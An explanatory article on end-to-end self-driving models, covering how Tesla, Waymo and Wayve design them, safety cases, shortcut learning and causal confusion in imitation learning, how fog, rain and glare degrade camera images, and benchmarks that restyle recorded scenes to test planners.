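# Self-driving cars, bad weather and visual distractors: how end-to-end driving models fail and what that means for their safety case

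## How end-to-end driving models work and what a safety case claims

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network trained to turn camera images and other sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. The older design, a modular system, divides the work between separate parts for detection, prediction, planning and control, which pass readable results to one another. Both have to cope with rain, low sun, dirty lenses and odd objects beside the road. A company that wants to put either on public roads also has to make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The choice of design affects this argument because an end-to-end model doesn't produce readable intermediate results, so engineers have fewer places to test it.

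### One camera frame in two systems

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h down a wet street at dusk. A frame from its front camera shows a pedestrian at the kerb, a traffic cone in the next lane and a smear of headlight glare on the road.

In a modular system, the frame goes to a detector, which produces a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and 1.5 metres right of the lane (confidence 0.91) and a cone 18 metres ahead and one lane to the left (confidence 0.97). The predictor combines this list with those from earlier frames and adds likely movements, such as a 60 per cent chance that the pedestrian steps out within two seconds. The planner uses these predictions to choose a path and a speed, such as staying in lane and slowing to 15 km/h, and the controller converts the plan into braking and steering. If the car fails to slow, an engineer can check the log to find the stage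 that went wrong. For example, glare may have hidden the pedestrian, so that the detector listed only the cone. The engineer can then add the pedestrian by hand and rerun the planner. If the new plan includes braking, the detector was at fault.

An end-to-end model converts the same frame into arrays of numbers, layer after layer, until the last layer outputs a path. Engineers can save all of these numbers, but nobody assigned any of them the meaning "pedestrian", and there is no list to correct by hand. Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, said in a February talk that eight 5-megapixel cameras with 30 seconds of history produce roughly two billion tokens, or units of input. The network has to turn these into two numbers, the next steering angle and the next acceleration or braking.

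Elluswamy argues that a list of detected objects loses information that driving needs. The talk's example is a puddle in the car's lane. One rule is to avoid puddles and another is to keep out of the oncoming lane, and the right choice depends on whether a car is coming. It also depends on whether the oncoming lane is empty or merely hidden from view, which the list may not record. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), a paper on planning for end-to-end driving, adds two more criticisms of modular systems: errors accumulate from part to part, and engineers optimise the parts for inconsistent goals. These are good arguments, but a network that can use any detail in the image can also rely on irrelevant ones.

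End-to-end models differ in how much of their processing an engineer can read. The simplest go directly from sensor input to action, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls them action-only models. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one early design that maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action.

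Engineers train other models to produce auxiliary outputs alongside the path, such as boxes around objects, a label for each pixel, depth estimates, or a map of which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. According to *AutoDrive-R²* (2025), UniAD (2023) was the first to join all the sub-tasks of driving in one cascaded model. Auxiliary outputs give engineers back something to inspect, but the path may depend on the same internal numbers as the boxes without depending on the boxes themselves, so a model can draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through it. *OccVLA* (2025) presents a model designed so that engineers can decode its 3D occupancy map for inspection, but the model can skip the decoding when it drives. Elluswamy described a similar option at Tesla, where engineers can attach such outputs during training and detach them afterwards.

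A vision-language-action model builds on a network that also handles text, so it can take instructions or describe the scene. According to the review of the field in *BLUE* (2026), many of these models write a scene description or a chain of reasoning before they produce control outputs. A sentence such as "pedestrian waiting at the kerb, slow down" is far easier to read than a layer of numbers, but the car's path may not depend on it. An engineer can find out only by changing the sentence or the scene and observing the path.

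### What Tesla, Waymo and Wayve run

The system Tesla describes comes closest to the pure form. Elluswamy describes one network that takes in camera video, audio, navigation instructions, and the car's speed and steering, and outputs the next action. In June 2026, Tesla (2026) still described version 14.2 of its Full Self-Driving software as "end-to-end driving models". The network can also generate a 3D reconstruction of the street, which engineers use for debugging, so it belongs with the models that have auxiliary outputs.

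Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system divided into three components. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and outputs detected objects along with learned features. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to generate the car's path. Training signals flow back through all three components, so the system is trained end-to-end, but its intermediate output still includes objects that people can read. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and leaves the architecture open.

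Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer non-negotiable and warns that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Waymo gave no test results to support this claim in either source, and Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest record.

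Wayve, a British company that licenses its software to carmakers, describes its system as one network that takes in sensor data and outputs motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed to that summary in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. According to Wayve (2026), the network in the car is distilled from a larger one, meaning that engineers train it to reproduce the larger network's behaviour, and it needs no high-definition maps. But there are signs of more than one network. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram. Wayve has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on a learned model for evasive steering and emergency braking, which the company would integrate with its general driving model.

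Understanding AI suggests that the three may differ less than any of them admits, and the public statements support this. Anyone judging such a system needs to know which intermediate results it produces while the car is moving and whether the car's path depends on them, because the label "end-to-end" doesn't specify either.

### How the models learn and how engineers test them

The usual starting point is imitation learning. Engineers record people driving and collect pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, where $o_i$ is what the sensors registered at some moment and $a_i$ is what the driver did. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make

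$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

as small as possible. Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the network's action and $\ell$ measures how far it lies from the driver's. Nothing in the formula refers to the driver's reason for braking. If wet tarmac happened to go with braking in the recordings, a network could lower the sum by reacting to wet tarmac, and such a cue is a shortcut. Elluswamy named these "spurious correlations" as one of the main difficulties of the approach. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

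The cheapest way to test the model is an open-loop test. Engineers replay a recording, let the model plan a path at each moment, and compare it with what the human driver did. The model's output doesn't affect the recording, so if it steers half a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the view from the human's position. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay where the surrounding traffic doesn't react to you. Small errors therefore never build up in the test. They do on the road, because the cameras of a car half a metre off course capture a view that few human drivers recorded, and the model's next action is less reliable there. The test can also mark down a path that differs from the human's but is just as safe.

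In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a road or in a simulator, and each action determines what its sensors pick up next. Tesla does this with a second network that takes the current video and the chosen steering and pedal actions and generates the next frames for all eight cameras. The driving model then responds to those frames, and the cycle repeats. Elluswamy showed a replay of an old incident in which the car had come rather close to someone walking a dog, and the newer driving model kept its distance. The generated street was missing a stop sign from the real one, which Elluswamy called unimportant. That was probably true for this test, but a simulator that loses stop signs would need a careful check before anyone relied on it to test whether a sign or a reflection changes the driving.

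### Where the system works, and who is watching

Test results and manufacturers' promises hold only for a certain range of conditions. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which an automated driving system is designed to work. For example, an operator might choose streets with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, without snow. Because weather can quickly worsen during a trip, the car needs degradation detection, a function that detects when sensor data is too poor for safe driving and warns the driver or starts a fallback such as pulling over.

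Evidence that a driving model can handle a wide range of locations is not evidence that it can handle a wide range of other conditions, such as weather. Wayve reports that in 2025 it drove in more than 500 cities without tuning the model to any of them, and that it had no earlier local data for 219 of them. That is an impressive geographic range, but the company did not include the number of interventions or a breakdown by weather.

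Driving systems also differ in whether a person must supervise them. The usual scale, which a Greater London Authority paper attributes to the Society of Automotive Engineers, has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it throughout. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the system drives within its operational design domain without anyone needing to supervise.

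The software does not determine a car's level of automation. Wayve says that one foundation model serves everything from level 2 to level 4. When its cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in early September 2026, a licensed operator monitored each one from on board. Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) gave no date for driverless operation beyond "some point in the future". New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) noted that the city's transport authority had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated vehicles. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin also began with safety monitors, and Elluswamy says the company had removed them by early 2026.

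With a supervisor on board, a company can count that person's attention as one of the car's safety measures. Once the supervisor leaves, the record from supervised driving is weaker evidence of safety than its mileage suggests. Waymo argues that supervisors may unconsciously compensate in situations the system would have handled badly. The argument serves Waymo's interests, but it is sound. For example, if the supervisor brakes slightly early at every rainy junction, the log will contain no failures there.

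### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An acceptably safe system still carries some risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) says this argument is difficult to make for automated vehicles because the developer has to show at design time that the remaining risk will be reasonable within the operational design domain.

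Imagine a town that wants to run ten driverless shuttles. A very small piece of the safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: with nobody supervising, the shuttle is acceptably safe on the town's streets at up to 40 km/h, by day, in dry weather or rain.
  - Sub-claim A: in these conditions the shuttle gives way to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross.
    - Evidence: in 20,000 closed-loop simulated drives past a crossing pedestrian, the shuttle hit nobody.
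    - Defeater: the simulator draws falling rain but never puts water drops on the camera lens.
  - Sub-claim B: when its cameras see too poorly to drive, the shuttle detects this and stops in a safe place.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false or its evidence insufficient. This one does not affect the results of the 20,000 drives, but it undermines the inference from them to sub-claim A, because a shuttle in real rain will have drops on its lens. The operator could repeat the drives with a wet lens or remove rain from the top claim. The evidence is limited even for dry weather. At 95 per cent confidence, no hits in 20,000 independent tries is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 6,700. Ten shuttles that each meet a hundred crossing pedestrians a day would reach 6,700 encounters within a week.

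### Why the claim is hard to split

For a modular shuttle, engineers can divide sub-claim A again. Let $H$ be the event that the shuttle hits a pedestrian it meets, and $D$ the event that the detector gets that pedestrian wrong. Then

$$P(H) \le P(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D).$$

Engineers can estimate the first term from labelled images of wet and dry conditions, without driving a vehicle. They can estimate the second by feeding the planner and controller correct lists of objects in simulation, with no images. Ideally, covering ten kinds of weather and light and 200 traffic situations then takes 210 sets of tests. If engineers replace the detector, the planner's test results remain valid.

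A pure end-to-end model has no list, so $D$ is undefined and only $P(H)$ remains. Engineers have to measure it on the whole system, where the same weather and traffic conditions now make 2,000 combinations. Auxiliary outputs help only partly. They restore a version of $D$, since engineers can check whether the model's detections were correct. But no separate planner uses those detections, so engineers can't estimate the second term by giving a planner a correct list. They have to run the whole model and select the drives in which the detections were correct.

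The modular split also has a weakness. It yields a low total only if a correct list contains enough information to drive safely, and in Elluswamy's puddle example it may not. The list shows no oncoming car because a parked van blocks the view. Each part can then pass its own tests while the car does something dangerous.

Waymo's design tries to keep some of the split. Its engineers can compare the encoder's objects with what was in the scene, and the validation layer supports a separate claim that no path which breaks a fixed limit reaches the wheels. How much that second claim adds depends on where the layer gets its information about the street. In Waymo's 2025 description, validation uses the encoder's readable objects and signals from the decoder, so a pedestrian the encoder misses in glare could be missing from both the plan and the check on it. Waymo has not explained in either post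 how far the layer can detect such a pedestrian by other means.

Kendall considers it naive to demand readable intermediate steps from any complex intelligent machine, and speaks of building a "behavioral safety case", one that argues from what the car does. That argument still has to be broken into smaller claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which works through the case of an end-to-end vehicle, first divides the argument by phase of development into requirements, testing and the period after release. An auditor can check the resulting claims, although many of them will concern the developer's work more than the car's behaviour. The argument can instead be divided by situation, with separate claims for pedestrians in rain, low sun and roadworks. This covers the risk only if the list includes the situations that change the model's driving,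 and a model that learned by imitation may react to things no driver would think to list.

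## Why a driving model can depend on details that drivers ignore

Bad weather or an odd object can make an end-to-end driving model fail in two ways. Sometimes glare, water or fog removes so much information from the image that nobody could find a pedestrian in it. At other times the pedestrian is still visible, but the model's path depends on something else in the scene. Engineers need to know which problem they have, because new training data won't restore a pedestrian the camera never recorded, and the model can still rely on the wrong detail after the lens is cleaned. They can check by showing the same image to a person or an independent detector. If either can find the pedestrian, the information was in the image.

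### What glare, water and fog do to an image

Each camera pixel measures light only up to a maximum, often stored as 255. When low sun or a headlight pushes a patch of the image to that maximum, a dark coat and the pale wall behind it produce the same number, and no later processing can tell them apart. A drop on the lens bends light from many directions onto the same pixels, which blurs neighbouring objects together. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) also reports that rain and snow make the recorded brightness fluctuate, and that fog produces halos around lamps and can leave condensation on the lens.

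Fog follows a simple law. Its droplets scatter light out of its path, and the share that crosses a distance $d$ unscattered is

$$e^{-\alpha d},$$

where the attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ expresses how dense the fog is. For $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre and an object 100 metres away, this is $e^{-2}$, so about 14 per cent of the light survives. At 20 metres, 67 per cent does. The edited street scenes in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) show the result: fog obscures a distant line of trees before it obscures a nearby signal pole.

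The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera. Koschmieder's law covers both effects, and *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, uses it to add fog to camera images:

$$I = J e^{-\alpha d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\alpha d}).$$

Here $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $I$ is the brightness the camera records. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40, the road just behind it 140 and the fog 200. At 100 metres, the camera records about 178 for the coat and 192 for the road, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 14. Software can restore the contrast by increasing it about sevenfold, but this amplifies the camera's random noise by the same factor. Lidar loses more over this distance because its pulse crosses the fog twice, which leaves $e^{-4}$, or about 2 per cent.

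Detectors can also miss objects that are still visible in fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) added synthetic fog to Waymo data and trained a separate perception model for each of five fog densities. In the densest fog, this raised recall, the share of objects the model found, from 7.6 to 23.2 per cent. Training can't add information to an image, so at least some of the objects missed before were still detectable. More than three-quarters remained undetected, and recall doesn't measure how many of those the fog had completely hidden.

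Rain also changes an image without hiding much of it. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (2025) found that hue and saturation changed most, and that errors in locating objects increased while errors in classifying them fell. A shift in colour leaves a pedestrian's outline intact, so if that shift changes the car's path, the model is relying on colour where it could have used shape.

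### Why training favours any cue that predicts the action

If the imitation loss counts only whether the network's action $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ matches the driver's action $a_i$, it becomes

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_\theta(o_i) \neq a_i\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. As with wet tarmac, a cue can lower this sum merely by accompanying the driver's action.

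In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training frames, something blocks the lane and the driver steers around it. A warning sign stands by the obstacle in 980 of them. A network could learn to steer around the obstacle whenever it detects a sign, or whenever it detects an obstacle's shape. The shape rule misses 40 of the 1,000 obstacles because they are half hidden or oddly built. In this example, both rules work equally well when the lane is clear, and shapes are as hard to recognise with a sign as without one.

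| What the network reacts to | Mistakes in the 1,000 training frames | Mistakes in 1,000 blockages where half have a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20 | 500 |
| Obstacle's shape | 40 | 40 |
| Either of them | about 1 | about 20 |

If the model relies on only one of the two cues, training will lead it to use the sign, because that halves the loss. It will then miss half of the blockages on roads where only half have a sign. A real network can combine cues, and reacting to either one would work better on both the training roads and these roads. But once the model reacts to signs, ignoring shapes causes a large loss on only 20 frames in 1,000, which may be too few for it to learn to use shapes as well.

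A test on new frames from the same recordings wouldn't reveal the problem. The sign rule would score 98 per cent and the shape rule 96, so an engineer who chose the model with the higher score would choose the wrong one.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from many fields of models using shortcuts that worked on standard tests but failed when conditions changed. In the simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. It had no way to learn from the training images that shape was supposed to matter. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that recognised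 which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

Testers can expose a shortcut by separating a cue from what it always accompanied in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models that carry out tasks given in speech or writing. If task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, the test pairs task A with cue B and counts how often the model attempts task B. The equivalent test for a driving model would show an obstacle without its usual sign and the sign without the obstacle.

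### When the cue comes from the driver's own action

Some of the best predictors of a driver's action are effects of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. On the road, a network that relies on the light will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes. A network with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information. This error is called causal confusion. The model bases its action on something that accompanied the driver's action but did not cause it.

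To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen of several video games. In Pong, a network trained with this extra information predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cited driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic game. A model with access to the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one without, but it needed more interventions (2.9 compared with 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the ratio is rough, but the better score on recordings didn't mean better driving.

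The same thing can happen without any light on the dashboard, because a model that receives several past frames can infer the driver's previous action from them. Suppose the model acts ten times a second and the driver starts or stops braking once every 20 seconds. Repeating the previous action is then right in 199 frames out of 200, and wrong in the one frame where the driver responds to something new. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of causal confusion. Its remedy works from recordings alone, whereas de Haan and colleagues' remedy needs trial runs or further questions to an expert.

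Later work has confirmed the pattern but has not found a general cure. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination of low open-loop loss and poor closed-loop performance. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists a related failure, the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the vehicle's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It concludes that most fixes address one form of the problem and that nobody has shown they work on others. Asking an expert for corrections during training applies more broadly but is expensive.

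Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to the same paper, researchers in one earlier work rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to feedback, meaning that the model's actions change what it sees next. The dispute affects which remedy to try, but it matters little for assessing a safety case, because under both explanations a good score on recordings is weak evidence of good driving.

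### How small mistakes grow in closed loop

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic account of how feedback makes small mistakes worse. Let a drive consist of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the model disagrees with the expert in situations that the expert's own driving produces. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

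$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the model's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's.

Until the model's first mistake, the car is where the expert would have taken it, so the chance of the model making a mistake during the drive is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the car may be in a position that no recording covers, and in the worst case every remaining decision adds to the expected cost. At most $T$ decisions remain, so the bound on the added cost is $T \times T\varepsilon$. For one minute of driving at ten decisions a second, $T$ is 600. If the model disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 decisions, isolated mistakes would add 0.06 to the expected cost, while the bound is 36.

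That is a worst case, and a car that drifts ten centimetres can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues showed that when the expert could easily recover from any single mistake, a different training method, DAgger, keeps the added error roughly proportional to $T$. DAgger lets the model drive, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the model reaches, and adds those answers to the training data.

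*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) later proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid growth with $T^2$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid it under certain conditions. The gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only with $T$ if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a single network capable of copying the expert makes all the decisions, and training uses the logarithmic loss. This loss penalises the model more when it gives less probability to the expert's action.

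But steering and braking are continuous, which makes imitation harder. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out small disturbances by itself. In their experiments, models that committed to several actions at once did better. They also proved that simple behaviour cloning works if the expert's recordings are varied enough.

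These results are about models that learn only from recordings, so they don't apply directly to a company that also trains its model by reinforcement learning in simulation. They still explain why a brief reaction to a distractor, such as a swerve away from a reflection, may turn into a longer one.

### Missed hazards and needless reactions

A network that reacts to warning signs instead of the blockage itself will drive into a blockage that has no signs. It will also steer away from a clear lane if a road crew has left a sign beside it. Tests have to count missed hazards and needless reactions separately, because a model that never reacts to pedestrians would have a perfect score for avoiding needless reactions to them.

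Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared how removing a pedestrian and changing an image's appearance affected the paths planned by six publicly released driving models. They took real frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edited versions of each. One removed the pedestrian, and the other kept the pedestrian but made the frame darker, bluer and noisier, roughly like night. An independent detector still found the pedestrian in 90 per cent of the darkened frames, so the edit had destroyed little of the information needed to detect them.

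In a test on 246 scenes from Singapore, removing the pedestrian changed the plan more than changing the lighting did in only 4 to 23 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. Many of these scenes called for no reaction because the recording car was stationary. The researchers therefore also told the models that the car was travelling at 4 or 8 metres per second, and selected the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. In 15 of the 787 such cases across the six models (1.9 per cent), the plan changed by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance when the pedestrian was visible.

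The result is striking, but the test is open-loop and covers 2.5 seconds of planned driving, so it doesn't count braking that would come a second later. It also paired invented speeds with images taken mostly from a stationary car, and this mismatch may have disturbed the models. But the outcome was similar at the true speeds, with one avoidance in 53 cases.

Yang and colleagues also tested for needless reactions. They removed a pedestrian who required no reaction and scored how stable each plan stayed, with 1 meaning no change. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model trained in simulation, scored 0.44. In the Singapore scenes where its plan shifted noticeably, the plan moved towards the pedestrian 32 times and away 13 times. The switch from simulated to real images may explain part of this.

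*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides visible objects into active, dormant and distractor. At a junction, the green light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting by the crossing is dormant because one step into the road would change what the car must do. A parked car on the far shoulder is a distractor. Under this scheme, slowing a little for the waiting pedestrian isn't obviously an error, while slowing for the parked car is.

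In the benchmark, models must also plan a new path from a written description of a change to the scene, such as the light being red. Most models either overreacted or kept their path for the original scene. Across models, the accuracy of answers about causes was unrelated to the accuracy of paths. A vision-language-action model that correctly explains why a pedestrian matters may therefore still plan a bad path around that person.

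### How human and machine vision compare

People are usually assumed to handle all these changes easily. For recognising objects in still pictures, that was largely true until a few years ago. Geirhos and colleagues described networks that labelled a cat with elephant-skin texture an elephant. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that when images combine one object's shape with another's texture, people go by shape in 96 per cent of the trials where they choose one of the two.

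Machine accuracy has since caught up. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions unlikely to appear in web images, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. They tested a large set of vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best people overall. They were far ahead on images with stickers or geometric shapes pasted over the object, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that broke the picture into bent vertical lines.

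The models still made different mistakes from people. The overlap between their errors and people's scored between 0 and 0.4, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means failing on exactly the same images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed older experiments after grouping the distortions by how hard people found them. Vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors, but people agreed with one another more than with any model.

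A human supervisor may notice what the driving model misses, because people and models seldom err on the same images. But supervisors can't predict when the car needs help from how difficult a scene looks to them, since the model may misread an image that they find easy.

Naming an object in a still picture is also very different from driving. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) comes closer, with basic questions about short sequences of driving images. The best model answered 57 per cent correctly, against 62.5 per cent for people. The best human score was 65 per cent with moving images and 56 per cent with the frames laid out as a collage, a larger difference than the one between people and the best model.

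### Whether drivers really ignore the weather

Drivers respond to the weather, but not always well. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, reports driving-simulator experiments in which people slowed down in fog but sped up under some other kinds of reduced visibility. A likely explanation, set out in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, is that fog leaves the edges of the view clearer than the centre, which makes speed seem higher than it is, whereas an even loss of contrast makes it seem lower. According to the same paper, people also overestimate distances in fog, which could help explain why they follow the car ahead too closely.

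Measurements on real roads are less reassuring. *Blind haste* found more speeding in low light and in fog, although fog accounted for only a tiny part of the variation, and less speeding in heavier rain. *Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* found no sign that drivers slowed down to make up for darkness. *Life-threatening motor vehicle crashes in bright sunlight* (Redelmeier and Raza, 2017) linked bright weather to a 16 per cent higher risk of life-threatening crashes.

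The claim that a human would carry on correctly is strongest for objects that are irrelevant to the drive, or for a change in colour that hides nothing. It is much weaker for fog, darkness and low sun. This matters for the lighting test by Yang and colleagues, which counts any change of plan in the darkened frame as interference. A model that planned to go slightly slower in the dark would score worse, even though many driving instructors would recommend slowing down.

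### Whether more data and larger models solve the problem

Larger models trained on more data may avoid some of these failings. Li and colleagues point out that large web collections already contain images with blur, noise and weather, so the training of models that use them covers many of the conditions in which older networks failed. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models pick out much the same regions of a picture as people searching for something, without being trained on eye movements. That could help a car look for hazards in the right places, but the experiments used still images.

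More data of the same kind doesn't change which cue is more accurate. With a million blocked-lane frames instead of 1,000, the sign rule is wrong in 20,000 and the shape rule in 40,000. But there are now 20,000 blockages without a sign, which may well be enough for a network to learn the shape too. A company with a large fleet can search for such frames and give them extra weight in training, which is probably the strongest argument for scale.

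Collecting exceptions to a misleading pattern works only if they exist and someone knows to look for them. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets keep systematic biases. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) makes the related point that methods that keep only the cues that work across several environments fail if the misleading cue was present in all of them. In the system that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses, part of the network could reproduce its target exactly by copying its input, so more data could never make this shortcut a worse solution.

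Pretraining on text and images hasn't removed the problem in the driving models that researchers have been able to test. Yang and colleagues scored how much safer each plan became when the pedestrian was visible. Two models built on large vision-language networks scored 0.01 and 0.02, three planners without such networks scored 0.03 to 0.10, and paths recorded from human drivers scored 0.57. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models did between 2 and 34 percentage points worse on causal questions than the general models they were built from, so driving training may remove some of what pretraining provided. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cautions that when language does improve closed-loop driving, the gain could come from a new shortcut through the text. These results don't establish how the larger proprietary systems behave, since outsiders can't run the same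 tests on them.

Extra bad-weather training has limits. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that training on synthetic adverse conditions improved detectors at first, then brought smaller gains, and could make them less robust if continued too long. And when fog completely hides a pedestrian, the imitation loss favours whatever drivers usually did in similar-looking frames. Most such frames have nobody in the road, so the usual action is to keep going. A model will learn to slow down there only if the drivers in its recordings slowed down, and the studies of speed in darkness and fog suggest that many did not.

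## Tests that change only the look of recorded scenes

A driving model may plan worse on rainy recordings than on dry ones simply because the rainy ones come from other streets, with busier traffic or harder junctions. Engineers can rule this out by editing a single recording to look as if it was made in rain, at dusk or with a noisy camera, while keeping the road layout, the other vehicles and the reference path the same. They then compare the model's plans for the two versions. The darkened pedestrian frames in Yang and colleagues' test were a small example of this method. Larger tests now cover thousands of scenes and many kinds of weather, lighting and camera fault.

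### navdream: 2,304 scenes in ten styles

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, navdream, from 2,304 scenes in NAVSIM, a public collection of recorded city driving that leaves out trivial stretches such as standing still. They used an image generator, Flux, to redraw each scene in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a faded vintage photograph and a toy-like computer game. With three camera views per scene, navdream contains 69,120 restyled images.

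navdream scores each four-second plan with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. With the weights listed in *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on another driving model, the formula is

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

The four factors in front stand for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The fraction averages progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two measures of comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). On a scale of 0 to 100, a path that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 94, while one that leaves the drivable area scores 0, however smooth it is. A breach doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene.

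Wang and colleagues tested three planners. LTF outputs one path directly, DiffusionDrive refines rough candidate paths step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. The results come from five of the ten styles, on 60 per cent of the scenes. The researchers kept the other five styles for training with domain randomisation, one of two remedies. The table gives each planner's score on the original and restyled images.

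| Planner | Original version | With domain randomisation | With a frozen DINOv3 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

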